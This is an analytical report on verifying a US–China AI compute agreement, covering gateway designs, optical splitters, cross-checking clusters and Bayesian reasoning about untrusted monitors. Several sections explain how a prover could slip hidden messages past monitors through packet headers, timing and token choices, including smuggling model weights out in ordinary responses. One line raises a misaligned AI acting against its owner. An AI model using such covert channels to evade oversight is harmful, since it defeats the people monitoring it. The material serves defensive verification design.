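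The agency's cameras and seals can stay in a facility between visits and send data back. Its cabinets are designed to reveal tampering, and its instruments show inspectors enough detail to judge when something is faulty. The warhead devices could not show inspectors that much detail. Langner and colleagues describe the agency's standard instruments as robust, with well-understood methods of authentication, but say they would reveal classified information if inspectors used them on weapons material.

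Some equipment serves both the agency and the state. For expensive detectors, Langner and colleagues discuss signal splitters, which would send the same signal to the facility and the agency without altering it, so that each could do its own analysis. Both sides would still depend on the same detector, and tampering before the split would give them the same false signal.

Inspectors from international bodies have used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by one treaty party to check another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report this in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala University, 2026), which analyses 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. They take this as support for having a new international organisation monitor AI computing continuously, with visits as a backstop.

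The ratio is a correlation from a small set of treaties, and the staff of an agency like the IAEA may not be the reason for the difference. Such an agency mainly watches civil sites, where a camera is easier to accept than in a weapons plant. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the precedents favour using the two countries' own inspectors. In the same data, bilateral treaties relied on the parties' inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Under the INF treaty, for example, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

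### How far the comparison with AI holds

The warhead devices show that two sides can examine a very simple machine almost completely, but data centres produce far too much data for a machine that simple. Kütt and Glaser's prototype needs 50 microseconds to take in one reading, so it can handle at most 20,000 one-byte readings a second. The pessimistic estimate for traffic from 100,000 AI chips is 1,260 petabytes a year, or about 40 gigabytes a second. Just reading that traffic would take two million of the Apple computers, and computing hashes would add to the work.

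A network tap could use a newer chip that is still old enough for a laboratory to image in days. The machines that rerun AI work need accelerators much like those they are checking, so they could not use such a chip. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects inspectors to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling. A warhead detector, by comparison, works for a few minutes while both sides stand next to it.

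The need for frequent software updates is another difficulty. The physics of a warhead's radiation hasn't changed since 1980, so a device with fixed software can stay useful for decades. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspection methods to need continuous revision, because capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. With each revision, the two sides would have to settle again who writes and approves the new software.

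The problem is in some ways easier for AI than for warheads. Digital records can be copied exactly, so each side can run the same check on its own machine, whereas a warhead can't be copied for inspectors. Inspectors can also test a tap with realistic traffic they generate themselves, while warhead inspectors have to use unclassified samples. A hidden switch could still go undetected in such tests, but it would have to distinguish the inspectors' traffic from the prover's.

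The lack of an accepted warhead device is also weaker evidence than it looks, because how much doubt a government will tolerate depends on politics. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, in which Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though neither number came from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. The Trilateral Initiative likewise ended before either government had to decide whether an information barrier was good enough.

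Daley also warns that better monitoring can make agreement harder. A host that fears what a rival could infer from the data will share less of it, and the inspector, now less certain, will ask for more access. Warhead designers have worked on this problem for three decades, even though their device only has to turn on a green light.

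## Can verification work without any chip that both sides trust?

Warhead inspectors and their hosts had to rely on the same machine, but in several recent designs for checking AI data centres, each side brings its own. Both machines receive the same data, each side watches what the other's machine sends out, and the only parts both governments have to trust are simple optical ones. In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published such a design for the boundary of a data centre. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, extends the idea to the machines that examine the records.

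### Glass instead of chips

The basic part is a passive optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one comes out of both. It has no circuits or software, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. A splitter on a fibre lets one side see everything the other side sends through it, with no chip in between that might alter what it sees.

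Some links must carry data in only one direction. For example, the American agency has to tell the examining machines which records to check, but China doesn't want those machines to send anything back along the same fibre. The low-trust draft calls for a transmitter with a laser but no light sensor, a receiver with a sensor but no laser, and an optical isolator between them, which blocks light travelling backwards. China can also put a splitter on the link and watch for light going the wrong way.

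Glass splitters remove the need to trust the other side's chips, but each side still needs some chips of its own that it can trust, because turning fast pulses of light into bits requires a transceiver with a sophisticated signal processor inside. Cankaya expects that securing the supply of such processors well enough for even one country's security agencies would take years and expensive infrastructure.

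### One message through the gateway

When a model in the Chinese data centre answers a customer's question, the answer leaves in packets through the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues would place where traffic is normally unencrypted. Each packet has a payload, which contains part of the answer, and a header, which contains addresses and other delivery information. The American agency can later check the payload by having someone rerun the model. It can't check the whole header that way, because the sender's computer can set some of its numbers freely, and China could use those numbers to send hidden messages.

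For example, a computer in the data centre picks one of about 28,000 port numbers when it opens a connection, so each choice can carry nearly 15 bits of a hidden message. A component called an active warden replaces the port number with a random one. It keeps a table of these replacements, using about 200 bytes per connection, so that replies still reach the right program. Fixed numbers would also stop the hidden messages, but some of these fields have to be unpredictable because an outsider who could guess them might hijack the connection.

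Neither side can supply the random numbers alone, since it could hide messages of its own in them. The two sides therefore make them jointly, in what cryptographers call a coin-flip protocol:

1. Each side's number generator picks a number and gives the other side a hash of it.
2. Once both hashes have arrived, the generators reveal their numbers, and each checks the other's number against its hash.
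3. Both combine the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match.

If China's number is 10110010 and the American number is 01100111, the result is 11010101, which is random as long as at least one side picked at random. The side that reveals its number last learns the result first, and could fake a breakdown if it disliked the result. It would gain little by doing so, because the generators prepare the numbers in bulk before the packets arrive, and the warden has to use them in order. Each generator also monitors the cleaned traffic through a splitter to confirm that the warden used the right numbers.

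The timing of packets can also carry a message, so the warden holds them briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. The data centre could still send a message by varying how many packets it sends in each 10-millisecond window. A link of 100 gigabits a second can carry up to 625,000 small packets in that time, so the count could convey 19 bits per window, or about 1,900 bits a second. Changing the order in which packets from different connections leave could convey far more. Cankaya and colleagues would fix both the number of packets per connection and their order, so that only the opening and closing of connections could still carry a signal.

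An American processor then hashes the payload, which commits China to its record of the answer. This processor reads China's data unencrypted, so China's secrets are safe only if the processor cannot send them out. It can send data only through a fibre to the American agency. A splitter on that fibre gives China a copy of the signal to check that only hashes leave. The signal also passes through a Chinese re-timer, which converts the light into electrical bits and then into new light, removing any message hidden in the timing or colour of the original light. A second splitter sends a copy of the re-timer's output back to the American processor, so that China cannot change a hash without detection.

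| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's number generator | The side that owns it | The joint number is random if either generator is honest |
| Active warden | Neither side has to | Both compare its output with the joint numbers |
| Hash processor | United States | China recomputes every hash |
| Re-timer on the hash link | China | The hash processor sees what the re-timer sends on |
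| Splitters and isolators | Both | Both inspect them |

The design is less detailed about what happens when one of these checks fails. The American generator has access to China's traffic, so China can't let it send a detailed report of the failure back to the United States. The low-trust draft lists how to raise the alarm securely as an open question. The warden is also directly in the path of the traffic, so a fault in it could cut customers off, whereas a device that only receives a copy of the traffic through a splitter could fail without interrupting service.

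### Three machines that check one another

The gateway only collects evidence. To examine that evidence, the low-trust draft proposes at least three small clusters inside the data centre, each isolated from the outside world: one trusted by China, one by the United States, and one by a third party. The clusters come from separate supply chains and share as little software as possible, because comparing their verdicts might not reveal a flaw common to all three. Splitters send the same records to every cluster. Each cluster reruns the work and produces a verdict, and a report leaves only if the verdicts agree.

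Because all three clusters have to agree on a report, China could obtain a false clean report only by corrupting both the American cluster and the third party's. If the United States wanted to hide a secret in a report's wording, it would need the Chinese cluster to produce the same wording. But any one cluster can block a report, and adding the third does not change that. The third cluster mainly helps after a disagreement, when two matching verdicts suggest which machine to investigate. It also exposes the prover's secrets to another government's hardware.

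Aircraft and railways already use computers that check one another, but mostly to guard against accidental faults. An academic design called SAFER PATH was meant to protect against hardware trojans by comparing the results of different processors. Its prototype used 30 identical cores on a single chip, so it did not test the diversity of processors that the method depends on.

Rerunning a large model requires fast AI accelerators, which few countries can make and none can fully inspect. The draft's answer is to split each cluster into a small trusted controller, the "instructor", and fast untrusted hardware, the "executor". They work as follows:

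1. The instructor receives the input, the model and the output that China says the model produced.
2. It gives the executor the input and the model but withholds the claimed output.
3. The executor runs the model and returns its own output.
4. The instructor compares the two outputs.

A rigged executor could repeat the claimed output if it knew it, but otherwise it has to do the work to get a match. The American instructor could therefore use accelerators that the United States does not trust. The instructor only has to compare bits, manage memory and check signatures, so its logic is simple enough for engineers to prove correct. The draft cites TrustGuard as a precedent, in which a small "sentry" rechecks a processor's arithmetic before any output leaves. The prototype's sentry took only 3,543 lines of hardware code. However, TrustGuard assumes that everyone trusts the same sentry.

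China might still reveal the claimed output to the executor. It supplies some of the settings for the rerun after the agency has chosen a record, and could try to encode the output in them. A short, fixed format for the settings would make this harder, and using executors from outside China's bloc would be safer still. The executor also reads the model and the customer's data in full, so withholding the claimed output does not keep them confidential. Only isolating the cluster and comparing its reports prevent a leak.

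### Messages hidden in the answers

Cleaning the headers doesn't prevent China from hiding messages in the answers themselves. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out a model in pieces hidden in ordinary responses. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using a random number derived from a seed. Someone who knows the seed can repeat the choice. But because of rounding differences, a verifier has to accept either of two tokens when the choice between them is very close, so the attacker can pick whichever one encodes the next hidden bit.

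Cankaya and colleagues base their figure of 0.1 remaining bits per token on this work. The model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so a free choice of token would carry about 17 bits. The checks of Rinberg and colleagues reduce this to less than 0.5 per cent, or roughly 0.1 bits. Cankaya and colleagues' total of 40 megabits a second for 200,000 chips is a worst case that assumes every chip produces 2,000 tokens a second for customers and the attacker controls every answer. Even at a thousandth of that rate, hidden text would carry far more than the roughly one kilobit a day available from faked failures.

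Exact replay could close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), another paper by Cankaya, concludes that modern software for running models is not truly random, so a verifier who knows the conditions of a run can reproduce its output from the same inputs, down to the last bit. According to the low-trust draft, the verifier needs to know five conditions: the type of chip, the exact model, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions, and the batch size (how many requests the chips processed together). Only the batch size changes while the system is running, and the prover can log it as a single number.

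MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that the verifier does not need the same chips as the prover. A program can reproduce the original chips' rounding by adding numbers in the same order. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and has not yet made the program efficient. The evidence that large systems can run predictably is better. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software for its V4 model that gives identical results at any batch size, apparently with little loss of speed.

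Even with exact replay, the prover must not be free to choose the conditions. If it could pick the seed, it could try many seeds until one produced an answer with the right hidden message, and the replay would still match. The seed could instead come from the jointly generated random numbers. The prover could also search for such an answer by varying the batch size, though less efficiently.

Cankaya and colleagues also suggest letting the warden make the final choice of token. The data centre would send the warden the scores of about 50 likely tokens, and the warden would add a little noise, choose one and send it back. The exchange would add microseconds to a step that takes about 30 milliseconds. But it would make the warden's job more complicated and let the warden influence what customers read.

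All of this applies to finished models that answer requests. Training is harder to verify because the chips exchange far more data and each step depends on the one before. Baker and colleagues warn that even an honest prover's program may depend on particular chips and their random behaviour. In some training experiments, however, the random variation looked small compared with the signs of cheating.

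The gateway also does not limit what outsiders can hide in their prompts, so an accomplice could send in data and instructions for a secret job. The results would be hard to get out only if the gateway were the sole way out of the building. A hidden radio, a signal on the power line or an untapped fibre would bypass it.

### How much of this anyone has built

Cankaya and colleagues have designed the gateway and simulated it in software, but have not built it. The Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. By their pessimistic estimate, 100,000 chips would send out 40 gigabytes a second, about 8,000 times as much. The gap is less serious than it looks, because Python is slow and other engineers have already made each main function run at 100 gigabits a second or more. The German stock exchange, for example, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

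Cankaya and colleagues would build the gateway from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. This makes a trojan harder to plan, because the manufacturer doesn't know what circuit the buyer will put where, although some connections are fixed. They calculate that hashing 410 gigabits a second would take up about 13 per cent of an FPGA that costs around $4,000. They expect a small team to need a few months to build a demonstration. According to the low-trust draft, the most advanced active warden so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and nobody has built a warden in FPGA logic.

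Later hardware work has covered only parts of the system. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the British engineering company Amodo Design, tested whether an ordinary server with a 32-core processor could hash everything on a link of 400 gigabits a second. Two of its methods kept up when packets were 1,500 bytes or more, but none did with 512-byte packets. A specialised Nvidia network processor reached only 162 gigabits a second, and Amodo Design has left an FPGA version for future work.

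These results are less encouraging for the gateway than they first appear. Both methods that kept up at 1,500 bytes, AES-GMAC and SipHash, use a secret key, and only someone with the key can compute or check the result. China has to recompute every hash in the gateway, so it would need the key. But neither method is designed to stop someone who knows the key from finding two records with the same hash, so China could find such a pair and swap one record for the other. BLAKE3, the method in the test that needs no secret key, kept up only with packets of 9,000 bytes, but a chatbot that sends each token separately produces packets of about 200 bytes. An FPGA may well solve the problem, since it can hash many packets in parallel, but nobody has tested that version at full speed.

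Cankaya also wrote or led most of the work behind this approach, including the gateway paper, the draft, the study of network taps and the paper on exact replay. The agreement among these four is therefore not independent confirmation.

### The interlock

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar device, called a verifier interlock. The prover isolates its machines so that all their traffic passes through the interlock, which hashes it in encrypted form. Later the verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that permitted work on the recorded inputs would have predicted it.

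This test gives a measure of how much could be hidden, rather than a simple pass or fail. In information theory, an outcome with probability *p* carries

−log<sub>2</sub>(*p*)

bits of surprise. If the rerun gives the actual token a probability of one half, that token could carry one hidden bit. At a probability of 99 per cent, the figure is about 0.015 bits. The verifier can add up these amounts and set a limit on the total, so the interlock can tolerate small rounding differences that would make an exact comparison fail.

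Each of the paper's three ways to rerun the work shifts the risk.

| Who reruns the work | Main risk to the verifier | Main risk to the prover |
|---|---|---|
| The prover, inside an enclosure the verifier controls | Someone smuggles the expected answer in | The enclosure records secrets |
| The verifier, inside an enclosure the prover controls | The prover tampers with the machine or blocks its result | The machine has read secrets and may leak them |
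| The prover, with a zero-knowledge proof | The proof software has a flaw | The proof reveals how the model is built |

The interlock is at an earlier stage than the gateway, with only a plan for a prototype.

### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

With zero-knowledge proofs, no American machine would need to read the model or the customer's data, so the three clusters would be unnecessary. The low-trust draft treats these proofs as a second plan in case they become efficient enough.

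In the best result cited, a single Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens. The same chip could run the model on that much text in less than a second. Proving every answer is therefore impractical, but random checks need only a few thousand proofs. About 30 such chips could prove a sample of 3,200 in a day.

In the same experiments, the work required grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. A model 100 times larger would therefore need ten times the work, or 300 chips for a day, which is 0.15 per cent of a cluster of 200,000. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the size of any model tested, and long conversations would add to the work.

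These proofs face obstacles besides price. They work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions. Converting the model to whole numbers hardly affects its quality, but its outputs no longer match the originals exactly, which again leaves room for hidden messages. A proof could in principle imitate the chip's rounding, but the draft calls this an open and intricate problem. Standard methods also reveal the model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a company may consider a trade secret. Researchers have found a way to hide the architecture, but only for the kind of network used to recognise images.

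A proof, like a matching hash, covers only recorded traffic, so the prover and verifier would still need the taps, splitters and guards.

### Should anyone still try to build a jointly trusted chip?

Cankaya advises researchers to give much lower priority to developing general-purpose processors and AI accelerators that two rival states could both trust. The low-trust draft notes that trojans are hard to rule out in advanced chips and that the warhead laboratories succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. New chips would also arrive too late. Cankaya wants equipment that states could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, built from parts already on the market.

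Other researchers expect open designs and overlapping checks to make shared hardware good enough. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set out an early version of the flexHEG design. Harack and colleagues suggest installing narrow-purpose monitoring devices in ordinary data centres and building one data centre, verified by both sides, for confidential computations. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, so that the system can still work if one layer has a flaw.

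Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could make individual parts more trustworthy, and would welcome this as an extra layer. Harack and colleagues' narrow-purpose devices could look much like the gateway. The two camps mainly disagree about the complicated machine that reads the prover's secrets. A single machine that both sides have verified would be cheaper and would avoid conflicting results, but one hidden flaw could let someone falsify the verdict and steal the data. With rival machines, a flaw in one produces conflicting results that both sides notice.

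For AI accelerators, the evidence from chip inspection favours Cankaya. Laboratories have missed changes on 28-nanometre chips and have not come close to checking a whole modern accelerator. For a simple boundary device, the case against a shared chip is much weaker, because destroying and inspecting all but one of a small batch might be easier than securing two separate supply chains.

The choice also depends on what the agreement is for. The gateway and the examining machines can only report a violation. If states want the chips themselves to block forbidden work, they need a component inside or next to each accelerator that both sides accept. A sealed chip might also need fewer guards than the low-trust design, which requires someone to watch the equipment continuously.

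### The dependencies that remain

In the example of American chips that report on themselves, the United States alone could make the chips leak Chinese secrets. The gateway improves on this. Its American hash processor also reads those secrets, but to send out more than an occasional bit, it would have to get past the Chinese re-timer, China's copy of the hashes, or the enclosure. China can't forge a hash without compromising an American processor, but it could still defeat the whole system alone if its contractors managed to lay one untapped fibre. Availability hardly improves, because either side can still block a report.

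| Approach | Chips both sides must trust | What both sides still share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and three examining clusters | None | Splitters, power, enclosures and guards |
| Gateway and zero-knowledge proofs | None | The same, plus the proof software |
| Interlock and an enclosed rerun | None | The enclosure, power and guards |
| Jointly trusted chip | The monitoring processor, at least | Its factory, the loading of its keys and the approval of its updates |

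"None" is correct only if the supply chains are separate. The $4,000 FPGA in Cankaya and colleagues' cost estimate comes from AMD, an American company. If all three clusters used it for their instructors, one American trojan could make all three give the same false verdict, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Under the low-trust draft's rule, China could not rely on that chip and would need one designed and made in China. A country without a chip industry would have to rely on an ally's, which would put it in the ally's bloc. The control table should therefore list each cluster's chip designer, factory and main software, so that the analyst can look for repeated names.

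Who installs the equipment matters as much as who supplies it. A splitter protects China only if it is on the fibre that leads to the American agency, and the clusters are independent only if nobody has secretly connected them. As with the taps, the draft leaves installation and power unsettled. It also leaves unsettled who should own the device that feeds records into the splitters. A rigged device could not get a false record accepted as genuine, because all three clusters would detect the wrong hash, but it could make an honest prover fail the check.

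Moving the taps further inside the data centre would make the two sides depend on chip vendors again. Cankaya estimates that taps on the outside links would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, while taps on the links between its machines would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent and could record only random samples. Within a rack, many of those links are copper, and a glass splitter cannot split their electrical signals. To tap them, the two sides would need a modified switch or signal-boosting chip, which only the companies that make those chips could supply.

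## How much does distrust of a supplier weaken a finding?

In all of these designs, one side has reason to distrust some supplier or installer. The verifier therefore has to decide how much to believe a report from equipment that the prover might control. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, gives a way to estimate this.

The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the error rates of a treaty monitor. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested that software against operators who disguise their work.

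### A clean report from a suspect monitor

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a Chinese data centre is breaking the agreement. A sound monitor would catch 90 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases without one. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a violation and 900 would not. The monitor would give a clean report in 10 of the 100 cases with a violation and in 891 of the 900 without. After a clean report, the chance of a violation is therefore 10 in 901, or 1.1 per cent.

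Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that China controls the monitor and uses it to hide every violation. Of the 100 violations, the monitor would hide 20 because China controlled it and miss 8 by ordinary error. The chance of a violation after a clean report is now 28 in 919, or 3.0 per cent.

In general, if *p* is the chance of a violation before the report, *m* the chance that the monitor misses one, and *f* the rate of false alarms, the chance after a clean report is

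*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

If *c* is the chance that the prover controls the monitor and *d* is the share of violations that a sound monitor detects, then

*m* = *c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

A better sensor reduces only the second part of *m*. With a perfect sensor, the figure would fall from 3.0 to 2.2 per cent. Keeping the old sensor and halving the chance of Chinese control would lower it slightly more, to 2.1 per cent.

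The 20 per cent should be the chance that China controls the monitor *if China is cheating*. A state that plans to cheat has more reason to tamper with the monitor than one that doesn't, so a figure averaged over both cases would be too low. If the right figure were 50 per cent, a clean report would leave a 5.8 per cent chance of a violation. If a cheating China were certain to control the monitor, a clean report would be no evidence of compliance.

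Repeating the check does not solve this, because if China controls the monitor, it can produce twelve clean reports as easily as one. After a year of clean monthly reports, the chance of a continuing violation would still be about 2.4 per cent.

### Why a second monitor may add little

If a second monitor of the same quality comes from an independent supplier, two clean reports reduce the chance of a violation to 0.9 per cent. If one compromise would give China control of both monitors, the chance is still 2.3 per cent, and a third monitor with the same weakness would reduce it only to 2.2 per cent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards that were supposed to be separate.

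| Second monitor | Chance of a violation if every report is clean |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Same quality, and one compromise affects both | 2.3% |
| Catches only half of violations, but China cannot control it | 1.6% |
| Same quality, and half the risk of compromise is shared | 1.5% |
| Same quality, with an independent supplier | 0.9% |

The crude monitor in the third row strengthens the finding more than a precise monitor that shares the first one's weakness would. A verifier with money for one more instrument should therefore check who could compromise each option before comparing their precision.

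Evidence that does not come from the prover's equipment can be useful for the same reason, even when it is vague. Harack and colleagues suggest using satellites and intelligence to learn roughly what another state is investing in computing and power, though these reveal little about particular computations. Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. No chip supplier can defeat all of these. But whistleblowing and interviews could fail together if the prover's government frightened its engineers into silence.

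Brand names are a poor guide to whether two monitors are independent. They may share:

- *A foundry*: chips from rival designers may come from the same factory, where one group could alter both.
- *Design tools*: rival designers may use the same software to turn their code into a layout.
- *Software libraries*: two separately written programs may call the same library to compute hashes, so one flaw could make both accept a false record.
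- *Installers*: one contractor may lay the cables for both monitors.
- *Power and testing*: both may depend on the same electricity supply, or on a certificate from the same laboratory.

The control table must also list these, or the minimal cut sets will omit them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* adds that attackers can rehearse in secret on replicas of the equipment. An attack that works reliably on one replica will probably work on every monitor of that model.

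Two monitors also have to cover the same violation. A power meter and a network tap at a declared site may check each other, but neither helps find an undeclared site.

### When the risk of getting caught deters cheating

So far the chance that China cheats has been fixed at 10 per cent, but good monitoring may lower it. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2009) studied computations that several parties carry out together on private data, where parties are willing to cheat but weigh the benefit against the risk of getting caught. Methods that made cheating impossible were usually too slow to use, so Aumann and Lindell designed faster ones that allow some cheating to succeed but catch any attempt with at least a set probability, which they call the deterrence factor.

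In the main protocol, one party prepares several encrypted versions of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With suitable settings, three versions are enough to catch half of cheating attempts, and ten catch about 90 per cent. The principle is the same as taking apart ten of eleven monitoring devices and installing the last.

The low-trust draft summarises the argument for treaties: cheating does not pay when the chance of detection times the cost of getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This rule fits a cheat who keeps the gain even after getting caught. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give the condition for a cheat whose attempt fails when detected. If *G* is the gain from successful cheating and *L* is the loss from getting caught, both compared with staying honest, the chance of detection has to exceed

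*G* / (*G* + *L*)

If the cheat keeps the gain, it has to exceed *G* / *L*.

| Penalty | Detection needed if a caught cheat loses the gain | Detection needed if a caught cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the gain | Over 9% | Over 10% |
| Twice the gain | Over 33% | Over 50% |
| Equal to the gain | Over 50% | Even certain detection does not deter |
| Half the gain | Over 67% | Even certain detection does not deter |

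Aumann and Lindell compare the second kind of cheat to a bank robber who may keep the money after getting caught. A state that has finished training a forbidden model and copied it elsewhere is in the same position. Daley argues that detection at that stage provides information rather than a warning. How early inspectors detect cheating therefore matters as much as how likely they are to detect it, because stopping a training run halfway denies the cheat most of the gain.

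Deterrence also fails if a government believes that a few months' lead would give it lasting dominance, since there may be no realistic penalty large enough to outweigh that gain. Daley notes that a leader who expected such an advantage would have little reason to accept monitoring at all.

When the verifier distrusts a supplier, the prover knows more than the verifier about who controls the monitor. If the United States thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the monitor is sound, and a sound monitor would detect a violation 90 per cent of the time, it would put the overall chance of detection at 72 per cent. But China knows whether it controls the monitor, so its risk of detection is zero if it does and 90 per cent if it doesn't. An additional check that China can't prepare for, such as an unannounced inspection or a source inside the company, would create some risk of detection even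 if China controls the monitor.

Faults can weaken deterrence by giving a cheat an excuse. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise anyone caught could blame an anomaly in the protocol. A monitor that gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of its checks on an honest prover falls far short of that standard. With one check a week, the prover would have a 41 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

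The model also assumes that whoever cheats cares about the consequences. A commenter on the low-trust draft pointed out that a misaligned AI system acting against its owner's wishes might not be deterred by the threat of sanctions against China.

### Alarms that the prover can dismiss

If everyone accepts that the monitor is sound, an alarm is strong evidence of a violation. In the 1,000 cases, the monitor would correctly report 90 violations and raise 9 false alarms, so 91 per cent of its alarms would be correct. But if the monitor is American, China can say that the United States fabricated the alarm, and other governments have to decide whom to believe.

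Suppose a third state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the United States controls the monitor and would make it raise an alarm whatever China did. If the alarm sounds, that state should now put the chance of a violation at only 33 per cent. Most provers in the example are honest, so most fabricated alarms would accuse an honest one.

| What an observer suspects | Chance of a violation after a clean report | After an alarm |
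|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1% | 91% |
| 20% chance that the prover controls the monitor | 3.0% | 89% |
| 20% chance that the verifier controls it | 1.1% | 33% |
| 20% chance of each | 3.5% | 28% |

A given amount of distrust weakens a report of a violation far more than it weakens a clean report. A verifier that supplies all the equipment can believe its own clean reports, but may not be able to convince anyone else when it finds a violation. It is therefore in the verifier's own interest to let the prover or a third state supply some of the monitors.

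### What would persuade a third state?

Asharov and Orlandi studied this problem in cryptography. In Aumann and Lindell's original scheme, Bob may catch Alice cheating but cannot prove it to Charlie, because Bob could have invented the whole exchange. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol gives Bob a certificate that anyone can check and nobody can forge to frame an honest party.

The protocol makes Alice submit locked answers to every possible question before Bob's choice of question can influence her. If both parties only signed every message, she could stop responding as soon as Bob asked a question that would expose her. The certificate also has to protect the accuser's secrets. In one flawed design, the accuser has to publish a decryption key to prove the offence, and the cheat can then use it to read the accuser's private data.

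A data centre could produce similar evidence. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway already sends both sides the same hashes, so China could sign each batch after checking it, and a third state could keep a copy. China could not then excuse a missing record by claiming that the American tap had invented the hash. The United States would also have to sign and date its request for the record, so that outsiders could see a refusal.

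Such evidence would prove that China had lost, altered or withheld a record, but not what the record contained. To show that China had trained a forbidden model, the United States would need something more:

- *An alarm from Chinese equipment.* China has no reason to incriminate itself, so this would be persuasive unless the United States could have tampered with the equipment.
- *A physical object*, such as an unregistered server or an untapped cable, found while people from both sides and the third state were watching.
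- *The third state's own observations*, such as satellite images, or a rerun of the disputed work on a machine it controls.

Even then, the culprit might be a cloud company, its customer or the government. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations. They can usually detect a violation sooner than a foreign verifier can, so a prompt report would count in their favour, while silence would suggest complicity. But a government could report a company that had been acting on its orders.

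### Separating a fault from cheating

The low-trust draft calls for an investigation procedure that always ends by identifying either a technical error or malice. It cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs. No one has worked out such a procedure for AI computing, but these steps would address the main sources of doubt:

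1. *Preserve the evidence.* Both sides seal the monitor and commit to the logs of the affected machines by hashing them.
2. *Change the supplier.* They repeat the check with a monitor that neither side controls. If the third state had put the chance of a violation at 33 per cent, a second alarm would raise it to 98 per cent, and a clean result would reduce it to 5 per cent.
3. *Test the excuse.* They compare the claimed fault with rates that they measured together before the dispute.
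4. *Look for a pattern.* A defective chip should make errors in whatever work it does. Errors that appear only in suspicious jobs, on many different machines, are harder to explain as accidents.
5. *Announce the result* as a fault, a breach or unresolved.

The figures in step 2 assume that any violation is still going on. China could stop it while technicians fetched the new monitor, so it is safer to repeat the check on stored records where possible.

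Step 3 can rule out some excuses. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of random memory errors. One found at most about one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other found at most about thirty. At the higher rate, counting each AI chip as one device, a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about one such error a week. The low-trust draft estimates that a cluster of this size handles 17 billion requests a day. Even if that one error spoiled a million answers, a sample of 3,200 answers from that week would have only about a 3 per cent chance of including a spoiled one. China could not plausibly blame ten mismatches in the sample on random memory errors. It could still blame defective machines, but it would then have to identify them and let the other side test them.

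Crashes are a more convenient excuse because honest computers crash too. Aumann and Lindell answer that each party can save its data to disk before sending a message and resume after a crash. They would be highly suspicious of a crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. Their argument is weaker for a data centre with tens of thousands of drives, some of which fail every week, unless the prover keeps a second copy of the data.

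A single event may prove nothing even when somebody is cheating. Aumann and Lindell give the example of a party who should toss a fair coin but makes it land on one side twice as often as the other. Only the pattern over many tosses is evidence of cheating. Investigators should therefore keep a record of unresolved cases and reconsider them when new ones occur.

The agreement should also set a consequence for unresolved cases, because without one, a cheating state would try to leave its case unresolved. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties, or penalties applied with some probability, to deter a state from committing a large violation through many small, ambiguous ones. This would sometimes punish an honest state, so the penalties would have to start low. Daley proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach, with responses ranging from closer inspection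 to loss of market access.

Someone still has to decide which result to announce. Daley proposes a jointly governed technical secretariat to receive and compare the evidence. Its board would have the same problem as shared signing keys. If the two blocs had equal votes, either could block a finding, so a state that both considered independent would need the deciding vote.

### Where each state stands

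**A dependent verifier** relies on equipment made by the prover's companies. China would be one if it checked an American data centre through reports from Nvidia's chips. It could believe an alarm, because the American side would be unlikely to fabricate evidence against itself, but it would have to discount every clean report. More reports from the same chips would not help much, but a simple power meter made in China, or a Chinese machine to cross-check the American one, would help more.

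**A dependent prover** has a rival's equipment in its data centre. If it is honest, it risks a false accusation that it may be able to disprove only by revealing secrets, so it gains from keeping its own signed copy of the evidence. A cheating prover gains from keeping the evidence ambiguous, because it can then blame an incriminating finding on the rival that controls the equipment. A prover that rejects every proposal for a neutral monitor gives other states some reason to suspect it, although it may simply fear espionage.

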